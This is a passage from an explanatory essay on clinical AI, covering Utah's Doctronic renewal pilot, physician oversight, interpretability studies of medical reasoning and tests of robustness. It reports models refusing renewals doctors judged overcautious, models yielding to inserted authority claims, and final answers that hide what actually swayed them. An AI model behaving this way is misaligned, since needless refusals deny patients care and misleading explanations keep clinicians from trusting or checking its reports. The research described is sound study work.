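The doctors' role is meant to shrink over three phases. For the first 250 patients, they review every renewal before it takes effect. For the next 1,000, they review every renewal after it takes effect, and from then on they review 5 to 10 percent each month. The system would therefore be autonomous from the second phase, and in the third no doctor would look at most renewals. The state says Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety in each phase before moving to the next.

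### What the renewal software can and cannot see

The record of dispensed medicines leaves out much of a patient's medical information. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what a full health record might add, such as blood tests and recent diagnoses. A patient who takes an antidepressant may have been diagnosed with bipolar disorder or become pregnant since starting it, and either change bears on whether the drug is still suitable. The software asks about changes in health, but a patient may not mention them or know that they matter.

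The office admits that this information matters most in long-term conditions, the kind the pilot covers. Even so, it recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their records or have a free video appointment. It argued that pharmacists and telehealth companies already renew prescriptions with little information, and that a strict rule would exclude people without a regular doctor. By one estimate, 22 percent of adults in Utah have no regular doctor.

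The office also relied on the list of about 190 permitted drugs, from which the state and the company had excluded those that need routine laboratory monitoring. But in the same memorandum it proposed requiring recent laboratory results for patients taking any of four listed drugs: chlorthalidone, which treats high blood pressure, and three drugs that prevent blood clots. It also proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. These corrections are sensible, but they weaken the argument that the list had already dealt with the missing information.

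Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had raised concerns about some of these drugs. Yet the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that the state had told it about the agreement only after it was made. In April, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The state refused because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). It said that several medical professionals had examined the plan before the launch. It has since set up a working group with the board.

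The American College of Physicians objects to the later phases on different grounds. It argues that a doctor should review each refill request when it is made, because the request may be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. How much this counts against the pilot depends on how doctors review requests now. The state's office says that a doctor covering for a colleague often approves a queue of requests with limited attention to each. A patient may lose little if software replaces that kind of review, but she loses more if it replaces review by a doctor who knows her.

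### The pilot's results so far

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. They asked for more information on the other 9 percent, and a second doctor then reviewed those cases. At least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97 percent of cases. The software declined to renew the other 28 percent of requests. Doctors agreed with 69 percent of these decisions and thought the other 31 percent were too cautious.

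For every 100 requests, the software recommended 72 renewals. The first reviewer would have approved about 66 of them and asked for more information about the other 6. The software declined the remaining 28 requests, and doctors would have agreed with about 19 of those decisions and considered about 9 too cautious. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. The state has started an independent review.

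A more basic limit is that the doctors judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem and the software's questions did not remind her, the software would recommend renewal, the doctor would see nothing wrong, and the case would count as agreement. Such agreement is fairly good evidence that the software handles the facts it has as a doctor would, but weak evidence that those facts are complete. A researcher could check whether they are complete by comparing a sample of cases with the patients' full records or by having a doctor interview the patients again.

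Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, said that the company, having seen the overly cautious decisions, can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would move the threshold for action in response to one kind of error. If the software becomes less cautious, it will approve some of the 9 requests it refused unnecessarily, but it may also approve some of the 19 that doctors agreed it should decline.

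About three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, but outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it planned to measure most of them in later phases.

In October 2026 a doctor still had to approve every renewal, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three further pilots that Utah announced on 5 October. One covers refills, another covers exercise plans for pelvic floor problems, and the third lets software from Nolla Health prescribe certain acne medicines. The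 acne pilot goes further than Doctronic's because the software can start a treatment. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) adds that the state has signed agreements with two large health systems to test AI tools and report their findings.

### Physician review after the consultation

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), Vedadi and colleagues at Google tested a similar division of work in a more controlled setting. A version of the company's medical chat system, AMIE, took a patient's history by text but was not allowed to give individual medical advice. It wrote a summary and proposed a diagnosis and a plan. A primary care physician later reviewed these, edited them where necessary and decided what to tell the patient.

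Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison, a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants and another group of physicians took histories under the same rule, and physicians reviewed their proposals too. The system's histories, summaries and proposals received better ratings than those of either human group, and so did the final decisions physicians made after reviewing its work. Physicians also spent less time on this review than whole consultations had taken in earlier research.

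The comparison probably favours the software. Clinicians do not normally have to avoid all advice while taking a history, and the researchers acknowledge that the study likely underestimates the clinicians' abilities as a result. Text chat also hides how a patient looks and moves. As in Utah, the reviewing physician had not taken part in the conversation, so she depended on the software to have asked the right questions.

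### Choices made before the clinician sees the case

The table shows who does each step in the three arrangements already in use. For Utah it describes the first phase.

| Step | LLM as second opinion | IDx-DR | Utah renewals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing patients | Doctor | Makers and FDA set limits, clinic invites | State and company set the drug list, patient applies |
| Gathering data | Doctor | Clinic staff take photographs | Software questions patient and checks pharmacy records |
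| Proposing options | Doctor and model | Makers fixed two options | Software, within the contract |
| Setting the threshold | Doctor, with guidelines | Makers, with FDA approval | Company, within the state's terms |
| Choosing | Doctor | Software | Software, then doctor |
| Carrying out | Doctor and patient | Clinic, specialist and patient | Pharmacist and patient |
| Following up | Doctor | Clinic and specialist | Company doctors, with reports to the state |

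A doctor who consults an LLM can still change most of these choices for an individual patient. In the other two arrangements, developers and public bodies have already made several of them for everyone. Hospitals do the same when they buy software. *To implement health AI, first decide who's accountable* (Justice, 2025) describes the AMA's advice that executives and committees should set priorities, evaluate vendors and monitor the tools. It also quotes an AMA officer saying that decisions "must still lie with clinicians". But by the time a clinician sees a case, a committee may have decided which tool she has, which alerts it shows her and how many patients she sees in an hour.

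The threshold is the least visible of these choices, and it always contains a judgement about values. Suppose a program estimates the probability p that a patient has an eye disease. Let M be the harm of missing the disease and U the harm of an unnecessary referral. Referral does more good than harm on average when

p × M > (1 − p) × U

which is the same as p > U / (U + M). If missing the disease is nine times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the clinic should refer anyone whose probability is above 10 percent. For a patient who would lose a day's pay and drive for five hours, missing it might be only four times as bad as the visit, and the threshold would rise to 20 percent. The makers of IDx-DR did not necessarily reason this way, but any fixed threshold treats all patients as if they weighed the two harms alike. A doctor could ask the patient how she weighs them. The program has no step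 at which anybody asks.

### Rodman and Zwaan's proposal to judge the pair

If the result depends on how people and software work together, testing the software alone will not predict it. Rodman and Zwaan made this argument about LLMs in a 2026 editorial in *BMJ Quality & Safety*. They criticise researchers who test an LLM as if it were an older decision tool that always gives the same output for the same input, because an LLM's answers vary and depend heavily on context. They also criticise those who test it as if it were a medical trainee who will one day look after patients alone, and they see no compelling evidence that LLMs can do this.

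Rodman and Zwaan propose evaluating the clinician and the model as a pair, and asking whether the pair makes better diagnoses than the clinician alone. An imperfect model could pass this test, just as a fallible colleague can give a useful second opinion. For example, a model might suggest diagnoses based on how common they are in general, while the clinician knows what is common in her own clinic. When the two disagree, she may reconsider her diagnosis. Rodman and Zwaan accept that automation bias remains a risk and that nobody yet knows which ways of working together are best.

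A made-up example shows why the accuracy of a doctor and a model working together can differ from what their separate scores suggest. Suppose the doctor is right in 80 cases out of 100, the model is right in 85, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right in 68 cases, only the model in 17, only the doctor in 12, and neither in 3. If the doctor could always recognise the correct answer when either of them had it, the pair would be right in 97 cases. If she chose at random whenever only one of them was right, the pair would be right in 82.5 cases on average.

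If the doctor chooses at random, the pair does better than the doctor alone, and so passes Rodman and Zwaan's test, but does worse than the model alone. For the pair to beat the model, the doctor has to choose correctly in at least 18 of the 29 cases in which only the doctor or only the model is right. A good study should therefore also report how the model does alone, even if nobody intends to use it that way. Otherwise a hospital could not tell whether the doctor's final choice improved on the model's answers.

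A clinician paired with software is also too small a unit for studying some arrangements. In the third phase of the Utah pilot, the software would handle most renewals without a clinician. The drug list, the missing health records and the waiting time for a doctor would affect patients regardless of what the software and its reviewers did. On the fourth view, researchers should compare whole services, as some trials of AI-supported mammography already do. Such trials are expensive, and when a service does badly, they may not show which step was at fault, so researchers also need to study the steps separately.

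### When nobody understands the whole

Someone who thinks the software or the clinician must understand medicine may object that this view accepts a group in which no member understands the whole task. Such a group can work well, as Hutchins's navigators did, but perhaps nobody in it will notice when it stops working.

Hutchins describes a case relevant to this worry, in which a ship's main compass failed on the way into harbour and the navigators had to use another compass and add several corrections to every reading by hand. They struggled at first, but after several dozen attempts they had settled into an efficient division of the arithmetic that none of them had planned or could have described in full. So a group can recover from a failure even when no member fully understands how it did so.

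But the navigators had advantages that a clinical arrangement may lack. They could hear one another and see from the chart when a result was wrong, and the senior ones had done the junior jobs. Each understood enough of the next person's work to question it. The surgeon's and the perfusionist's knowledge overlaps in a similar way. In Utah, the reviewing doctor understands the medicine but sees only the answers the software collected, and the pharmacist may know the patient but not her blood tests. They also cannot work out a new division of work with the software unless engineers change it.

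To meet the objection, the arrangement should include, for each serious error that people can foresee, a person or check able to detect it. No one person has to understand everything. The best protection against unforeseen errors is probably people who understand neighbouring parts of the work and have time to ask questions. The arrangement can therefore draw on people's biomedical and clinical understanding without requiring the software to have either.

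### When nobody seems to have chosen

Another objection is that talk of shared decisions can hide who made them. If a patient asks why she got a drug that harmed her, "the system decided" does not answer her question, and each participant can blame another. The Utah contract, for example, protects a Doctronic clinician from certain disciplinary action when the clinician's only role in a renewal is as the "named prescriber". In the later phases, a prescription could therefore carry the name of a doctor who had never considered the case.

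Doctronic's terms of service added to the problem by stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and that its services create no doctor-patient relationship. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy objected that the company was in effect exercising clinical judgement. It proposed deleting the malpractice clause and no longer applying the clause about the doctor-patient relationship to renewals.

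Defenders of the fourth view can answer that dividing a decision into steps makes it easier to see who chose. Suppose a patient in the pilot bleeds badly while taking a renewed blood thinner. Named people at the company and the state put the drug on the list. Others at the company wrote the questions about bleeding and set the threshold for sending an answer to a doctor. The contract requires Doctronic to log every decision point in the software, so an investigator should be able to see what the patient said and what happened next. Asking only whether the doctor or the software decided would overlook most of these people.

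This answer works only if someone keeps such records and lets outsiders see them. Utah has published the contract, the drug list and its own criticisms, which is more than a patient could expect from most hospitals that buy software. A trainee who consults a free chatbot on her own phone may leave no record of it in the patient's notes. Even a complete record would not settle how to divide the blame or the cost among the people it names. It also might not name anyone responsible for checking that the steps fitted together, and the gap in the state's health records lay between the steps. The company's software used the information it had and the reviewing doctors judged what they saw, so an arrangement like this needs someone whose job is to ask what information both lacked.

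## Do current models understand medical content?

When a model understands more about medicine, the people around it need to supply less of that understanding themselves. Researchers have looked for such understanding by testing models' answers and by examining the computation that produces them. Some philosophers think that even good answers alone can never show whether a model understands medicine.

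### The Chinese room

In 1980 John Searle described a room in which he answers letters in Chinese, a language he cannot read. He has a rulebook in English. For every string of characters that arrives, he looks up which characters to send back, and the rules are so good that his correspondents take him for a native speaker. He still has no idea what the letters are about. Loginov, Vasilyev and colleagues (2026), in *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room*, set out the argument in four steps, which come to this:

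1. A computer program works only on the form of symbols.
2. Working on form is not enough to grasp meaning.
3. To understand something is to grasp its meaning.
4. So running a program is not enough for understanding.

If Searle's argument is right, a perfect score on a medical exam is no evidence of understanding, because he could have produced the same answers by following a rulebook without understanding them.

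The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that the whole system of Searle, the rulebook and the papers may understand Chinese even though Searle alone doesn't. Searle answered that adding paper to a person who understands no Chinese cannot create understanding. He also said that he could memorise the rules, do everything in his head and still understand no Chinese.

Loginov and colleagues test this answer with another thought experiment. Suppose the chemicals that carry signals between a Chinese speaker's brain cells stop working, and a tiny demon delivers every signal instead. She still talks as before. Searle would presumably have to agree that she still understands Chinese, although the demon does not. So a system can understand even if one of its parts doesn't.

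Searle could reply that the woman sees, remembers and acts in the world, while the man who memorised the rules has only characters. Loginov and colleagues prefer an objection that follows from this difference. They doubt that a room cut off from the world could keep up an unrestricted conversation, because ordinary talk depends on time, place and shared circumstances. If a nurse wrote that a patient looks worse than he did ten minutes ago and asked what to check first, the room would need to keep track of the patient and the time to answer well. Searle can forbid such questions, but then the room has not matched a human speaker, and if he connects the room to the world instead, it is less obvious that nothing in it understands.

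Loginov and colleagues apply the same dilemma to LLMs. They conclude that Searle has not proved that programs cannot understand, which is much weaker than claiming that some programs do.

Searle also meant conscious understanding, and MYCIN could have avoided its mistake about cholera without that. A doctor who wants to know whether software will predict what happens to an untreated patient therefore does not need to answer Searle's question.

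### The argument from form

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who devised the thought experiment about an octopus on a telegraph cable, made a different argument in 2020. They took meaning to be a link between words and something outside language, such as what a speaker wants to communicate. In their view, a model trained only on text cannot learn that link because its training data contains only the words.

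Many current models no longer fit this description, because developers also train them on images and on people's ratings of their answers. A more basic question is how much a model can work out about the world from text alone. That depends on what training produces inside the model, which researchers can partly observe.

### Three tiers of understanding inside a model

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, the philosophers Beckmann and Queloz (2025) start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts connect. They distinguish three tiers of understanding, each requiring a different kind of internal evidence.

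The lowest tier is having concepts. An LLM turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with many dimensions. A feature is a direction in that space that the model uses to represent something. To show that a direction represents the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, researchers have to find that it responds to many descriptions of the bridge, responds strongly to little else, and affects what the model writes.

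Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found such a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions in several languages. When the researchers held the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. A medical equivalent would be a feature that responds to "myocardial infarction", to a patient's own description of a heart attack and to an ECG showing one, and that changes the model's advice when researchers suppress it. This would be evidence of semantic understanding, though it would not have persuaded Searle, who would have considered a list of numbers to be only form.

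The middle tier is representing the state of the world, which includes facts that connect concepts, and how those facts change. The best example is Othello-GPT, a small model that Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained on lists of moves from games of Othello, without showing it a board or the rules. One move in Othello can flip many discs, so the list doesn't directly show who holds a given square. Yet the model nearly always produced legal moves, even in games with an opening the researchers had left out of its training.

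Neel Nanda and colleagues then looked for the board inside the model with linear probes. For each square, a probe computes a score for each possible state (mine, yours or empty):

score = w · x + b

Here x is the model's list of numbers at that point, and w and b are values fitted to examples where the researchers knew the state of the board. The highest score gives the probe's prediction. The 64 probes recovered the board almost perfectly. When the researchers changed the representation, for instance by erasing a disc from it, the model produced moves that were legal only on the changed board.

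Othello-GPT therefore learned from text alone something that works like a board, which is good evidence against the strongest version of the argument from form. It is much less certain how far the result extends to medicine. Othello has 64 squares and no hidden information, while a patient's condition has no fixed list of parts and doctors see only some of it. Beckmann and Queloz give a similar warning, and add that the model relied less on its board towards the end of a game, perhaps because shortcuts worked well enough by then.

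The highest tier is grasping a principle that connects many facts. Nanda and colleagues trained another small model on sums in which the total starts again from zero at 113, so that 55 + 71 gives 13. At first the model got its training examples right and new sums wrong, as it would if it had memorised the examples. After about 10,000 passes through them, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100 percent. The researchers found that it was treating numbers as positions on circles. In effect, it scored each possible answer c to the sum of a and b as follows:

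score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

Each k stands for a circle that the numbers go round k times. On the circle for k = 1, 12 and 14 score almost as high as 13. On the circle for k = 2, they score lower, but 69 and 70 also score high because they are about half of 113 away from 13. When the scores from five circles are added, 13 has clearly the highest total. The researchers tracked how this mechanism replaced memorisation during training by disabling it, and then by disabling everything else.

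Biomedical understanding would need something like this for disease. A mechanism that related fluid loss to blood pressure and time could predict what would happen to a cholera patient, even in a case no textbook describes. Evidence that a model has such a mechanism is much harder to find than evidence that it has the concept of cholera.

### A diagnosis the model did not state

The most detailed study of what happens inside a model when it answers a medical question is by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025). *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes the study and assesses what it shows.

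Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a short case. A 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. The model had to complete a sentence naming the one other symptom a doctor should ask about. Its most likely answer was visual disturbances, and its second most likely was too much protein in the urine.

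Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy that raises blood pressure. Neither the case nor the answer mentioned preeclampsia. The model could have gone straight from words such as "headache" and "30 weeks" to words that often occur near them in medical texts, or it could have represented the disease first and then its other signs.

To find out, the researchers trained a second network to reproduce the model's computation using parts, called features, that are easier to interpret. Only a few features are active at any moment, and each tends to stand for one concept. The researchers then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later ones and removed the small contributions. This produced an attribution graph, a diagram of the main routes from the prompt to the answer. In it, the patient's findings activated features for preeclampsia, which activated features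 for its other signs, which led to the answer. Features for a rival diagnosis, disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts, were also active.

A diagram like this could still show a by-product of the computation, so the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features and ran the model again. Its top answer changed to decreased appetite, a sign of the rival diagnosis. The unstated diagnosis had therefore helped produce the original answer.

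This is good evidence that, in this case, the model used a concept of the disease to connect its signs, which goes some way towards semantic understanding. It is weaker evidence of biomedical understanding. A student who had memorised the signs of preeclampsia could answer the same way without knowing why the disorder makes the kidneys leak protein. Lindsey and colleagues changed the model's representation of the disease and saw its answer change. To test for biomedical understanding, researchers would have to change some part of the disease process in the question and see whether the model predicts the consequences through internal steps that match the biology.

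The study also covers only one textbook case and a small model that is now old. The graph only approximates the computation, and the researchers' "preeclampsia feature" is a group of features with slightly different contents. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells the model and developed the method. Queloz and Beckmann, who work at universities and research institutes, think the trace supports trust in the model only for this type of diagnosis in this type of case.

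### Good mechanisms alongside shallow ones

A model may represent a disease in one case, use a shortcut in the next, or do both at once. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" of mechanisms. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, for example, one part of it computes a rough total of about 92, another computes the last digit, 5, and the two results combine to give 95.

Researchers have found a mechanism in language models that correctly detects whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but mechanisms that respond to how plausible the sentences sound can outweigh it. The models are then less likely to classify a valid argument as valid if its premises are odd. A similar failure in medicine would be most dangerous with rare diseases, where the correct conclusion often sounds unlikely.

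A wrong answer does not show that a model lacks the right mechanism. Queloz and Beckmann describe other possible causes: the mechanism may not have become active, it may have worked from a garbled version of the case, other mechanisms may have outweighed it, or the model may have had too little room to compute. In one experiment on balancing brackets, researchers raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100 percent just by strengthening reliable mechanisms the model already had.

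Correct answers can also mislead us about what a model understands. Eshuijs and colleagues (2025) trained the language model GPT-2 to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. It did so reliably, but partly by using the names of actors who tended to appear in one kind of review. When the researchers replaced such a name with that of an actor who tended to appear in the opposite kind, the model often changed its classification.

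Beckmann and Queloz concluded in the earlier paper that a model with so many shallow mechanisms cannot be trusted in the way people trust a mind that works from a few principles. In the later paper they are more positive about the mixture, because several rough mechanisms can be accurate together, as in the addition example. They now say that a model understands a case if the case correctly activates mechanisms that fit the problem, and those mechanisms control the output. They use "depth" for how accurate and general the mechanisms are, and "hold" for how reliably they control the output.

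We learn a little about depth from the preeclampsia trace and almost nothing about hold, because Lindsey and colleagues followed only one case. A hospital needs to know about both. It could estimate hold from a model's record, but Queloz and Beckmann argue that this is difficult for the cases in which doctors most want advice. When a doctor asks a model what is causing a puzzling patient's illness, she would need to know the answer already to tell which earlier cases resemble this one. This is a fair objection to relying on an overall score, though she can often make a rough comparison from the patient's age, symptoms and test results.

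### o1-preview and physicians in the emergency department

Most published scores are also limited because the tests didn't use data from real patients. A review cited in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) found that only 5 percent of 519 evaluations of LLMs in health care used such data. The rest used material such as exam questions, some of which models may have seen in training.

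A study led by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Stanford avoided this problem in one of its experiments, which Narang (2026) describes in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* The researchers took 76 randomly selected cases from the emergency department of a Boston hospital and compared second opinions from physicians with those of o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024. The opinions were based on the information available at three points: arrival, first contact with a physician, and admission to a ward or intensive care. Two doctors rated the opinions without knowing which came from the model.

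The model did as well as the physicians or better at every stage. Its lead was greatest when patients arrived and the least information was available. The physicians and GPT-4, an older model in the comparison, also improved as more information came in.

This is strong evidence against the idea that LLMs only recognise exam questions, because the model can hardly have memorised the answers to cases from a hospital's own records. The result also fits the view that the model has concepts of diseases and associates them with the right findings. But diagnosis is a weak test of biomedical understanding, because one can match findings to diseases very well without knowing how the diseases work. Doctors do this too, so the comparison doesn't show that the physicians relied on mechanisms either.

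Sivanathan and colleagues also point out that, in the study, the model was not significantly better than the physicians at including diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. This is not evidence that it was worse, but those diagnoses matter most for safety. The model also worked from text that clinicians had written. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told Narang that LLMs are good at combining information that a physician has already selected, but not at examining a patient, noticing hesitation in a voice or calling other people to find out more.

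*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* has thirteen authors, eight of whom are affiliated with Atman Labs, an AI company that may benefit from doubts about general-purpose LLMs. But the paper's criticisms here concern facts about the study that others can check. Newer models have since replaced o1-preview, but its scores remain useful as a minimum for what an LLM could do with real records.

### When the question changes

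Someone who understands a question should give the same answer when only the wording changes and a different answer when the relevant facts change. Researchers can test whether models do both by altering questions the models already answer well.

In 2025 Suhana Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option in exam questions with "none of the other answers", which then became the right choice. A model that only recognises the usual answer should do worse on such questions, and the models they tested did. The change also makes a question harder for a person, who must now rule out every other option instead of finding one that fits. The fall in accuracy therefore suggests that the models rely partly on familiar answers, but it does not prove that they rely on nothing else.

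Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested whether models give the same answer when a question is reworded. They took 150 questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam, had GPT-4o-mini write three paraphrases of each, and counted how often six models kept their original answer. MedGemma, a Google model trained on medical texts, did so about 90 percent of the time, GPT-4o-mini 84 percent, and OpenBioLLM, a much smaller biomedical model, only 49 percent. Training on medical text was not enough to make a model's answers stable.

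Some of the instability may come from paraphrases that drop clinical details. One question described a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect, and GPT-4o-mini changed its answer when given a paraphrase. As printed in the paper, that paraphrase mentions only "distinct facial features". A doctor might also change her answer if she no longer knew about the cleft palate.

### When the context is misleading

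A model in a hospital also has to handle false information. A doctor may record a wrong diagnosis that colleagues copy from note to note until it looks like established history. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) tests how easily false statements like this change a model's answer.

They used 8,627 questions from a benchmark called MedMisBench and added one sentence to each. In one version, the sentence was an invented clinical claim that supported a particular wrong answer. In another, it asserted that this answer was correct without giving a reason. They tested a small open model derived from DeepSeek-R1, a larger open model from OpenAI called gpt-oss-120b, and GPT-5.4, a commercial OpenAI model newer than any other named in this section. The table shows how often each model chose the wrong answer that the added sentence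 supported.

| Model | After an invented clinical claim | After a bare assertion |
|---|---|---|
| Small DeepSeek-R1 model | 63% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% |

These models were often capable of better answers. The small model answered 47 percent of the questions correctly without an added sentence, 20 percent after a false claim and 13 percent after a false assertion. Sivanathan and colleagues report a similar drop on the full benchmark of 10,932 items, where average accuracy fell from 71.1 to 38.0 percent.

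The two kinds of sentence test different things, because a bare assertion contains no medicine. A model that follows one may understand the disease and still defer to whoever seems to be speaking. GPT-5.4's results support this explanation. Asserting the wrong answer made the model 71 percentage points more likely to choose it when the sentence included a claim of authority, 53 points when it had no stated source, and only 4 points when it came from the patient. It is reasonable to discount a patient's guess at the diagnosis, but the patient may be the only person who knows that the record is wrong.

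An invented clinical claim is a better test of biomedical understanding, because someone who knows how the disease works has grounds to reject it. GPT-5.4 followed such claims about a third as often as the small model did, which suggests that stronger models resist them better, but it still followed them on about one question in five. A doctor might also accept some of the claims, and the experiment did not compare the models with people.

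### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A model's explanations often do not describe its computation accurately, so people cannot reliably judge its understanding by reading them. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining an estimate of the sum with its final digit, but it explained that it had added the units and carried the one, as children learn to do at school.

Bolla and colleagues looked for the same gap in medical answers. They asked each model to name the clinical concepts behind its answer, then removed one of those concepts from the question and asked again. If the answer changed, they counted the concept as having mattered. Only 23.3 percent of the concepts met this test. The share was lower for correct answers (21.2 percent) than for wrong ones (39.8 percent). Different models also tended to give different reasons for the same answer. Pairs of models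 agreed on about 81 percent of answers but shared only 8.8 percent of the concepts they cited.

Bolla and colleagues infer that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and add plausible reasons afterwards. This may be true, but their test cannot establish it. Suppose a doctor diagnoses a heart attack from chest pain, a typical heart tracing and raised troponin. If someone deletes the chest pain from the notes, she will still make the same diagnosis, although the pain was one of her real reasons. Easy questions tend to have several clues to the same answer, and models mostly get them right, so correct answers would score low on this test even if every stated reason were real.

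The higher score for wrong answers may also have a simpler explanation. A model that is unsure may change its answer when asked again, whatever the researchers removed. In the newborn's case, the test counted DiGeorge syndrome as a concept that mattered because the answer changed after its removal. But that diagnosis does not appear in the printed case, so it is unclear what the researchers removed. The study is therefore weak evidence about how often the reasons models give are false, and it used small or older models.

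Linzmayer and Elhadad have better evidence, because they knew what had changed the answer. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they give a final response. On a subset of 1,153 questions, the researchers checked whether the trace and the final response each mentioned the added sentence. The traces omitted it in only 2 to 19 percent of cases, but the final responses often omitted it. GPT-5.4's final responses omitted the false clinical claim 52 percent of the time and the bare assertion 87 percent of the time.

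Of the GPT-5.4 responses that did not mention the assertion, 61 percent had adopted the wrong answer. A doctor would therefore have read the asserted answer, with no mention of the assertion, in about 53 percent of all its responses to these questions. The false clinical claims were less of a problem in this respect, because only 2 percent of the responses that left them out had adopted the wrong answer.

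A misleading sentence can also influence a trace without being mentioned in it. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 such traces from the small model and cut each one off at various points. They then gave the model the beginning of the trace with the same question, minus the misleading sentence, and let it finish. If the model still reached the wrong answer because of the beginning, the influence must already have been there. The wrong answer became as likely as not about a third of the way through a typical trace when the misleading sentence was a false clinical claim, and nearly three quarters of the way through when it was a bare assertion. The sample is small, and models may also settle on an answer late in the trace on ordinary questions.

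Companies that sell the strongest models usually withhold the full trace, so clinicians often see only the less informative part of the output. When the researchers gave another LLM an open model's trace and described what to look for, it caught 78 percent of the misled answers and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the others. It never caught more than 32 percent when it saw only the final responses.

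Having a model write out its reasoning does not reliably improve its answers either. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks using real clinical text in nine languages, both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning lowered the average score of 82 models. The loss was small for the better models (1.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.5 for GPT-4o) and larger for the weaker ones. Many of the tasks involved picking out terms or assigning codes, which may require little reasoning, and the models are no longer current. Scores held up better when the reasoning stayed close to the medical concepts in the patient's text, so the content of the steps seems to matter more than whether they are written out.

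### What the patient has not mentioned

All these tests give the model a case and require an answer, but clinical understanding also involves gathering the facts of the case. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a 41-year-old woman who tells a symptom checker that she has had a headache since the day before. She doesn't mention that it reached its worst within seconds while she was lifting a suitcase, which suggests bleeding around the brain, and the software doesn't prompt her for this. It lists a bleed among the possible causes but recommends routine follow-up.

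One test of this problem used 1,000 simulated consultations about headache. With a complete history, models identified the correct diagnosis 97.5 percent of the time. With only 20 percent of the information, they responded that a diagnosis was not yet possible in 13.8 percent of cases, compared with 5.2 percent when the history was complete. They should have done so far more often, and the range of diagnoses they considered was no wider. The models evidently had information about the diseases but took too little account of what was missing. Simulated patients are a limited substitute for real ones, but they let researchers know exactly what information the model lacked.

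Sivanathan and colleagues blame the way developers train LLMs. Models learn to predict likely text and then to produce answers that users like. In their view, nothing in this training makes a model treat a missed bleed as worse than an unnecessary scan. This explanation is less convincing than the results. Othello-GPT also learned only to predict the next item in a list, yet it developed a representation of the board, so the training task does not settle which mechanisms a model develops. Google's AMIE also received high ratings for the histories it took, which suggests that not all systems are poor at asking questions.

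There is less evidence about whether models grasp what a patient wants. Narang reports that o1-preview also did better than physicians on tasks about the goals of care, meaning what treatment should achieve for the patient. But the study used written cases, and a model that reads about a patient's wishes does not have to discover them. The doctor treating Varga's Sicilian patient had to talk to her again to learn why she refused surgery. Testing a model for that kind of understanding would require a patient, or an actor, who has such a reason and gives it only when asked.

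## Does a lack of understanding show up as harm to patients?

When a model relies on a false statement in the notes or does not ask about a missing symptom, the mistake harms the patient only if it changes her care. Researchers do not seem to have tested directly whether models that understand less do more harm. But they have tried several tools on real patients, live records or members of the public, and the results do not match how much understanding people would attribute to each tool. Few people would say that simple predictors understand anything, yet one of the two tested did well and the other did badly. LLMs do well on written cases but have made less difference in use than their scores would suggest.

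### A mammography tool that did well

The Swedish MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial tested Transpara version 1.7.0, a program from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. The program gives each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marks suspicious areas.

In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, one radiologist read the examinations that the software scored 1 to 9 and two read those it scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software's score therefore determined how many radiologists read each examination, but at least one still read every examination.

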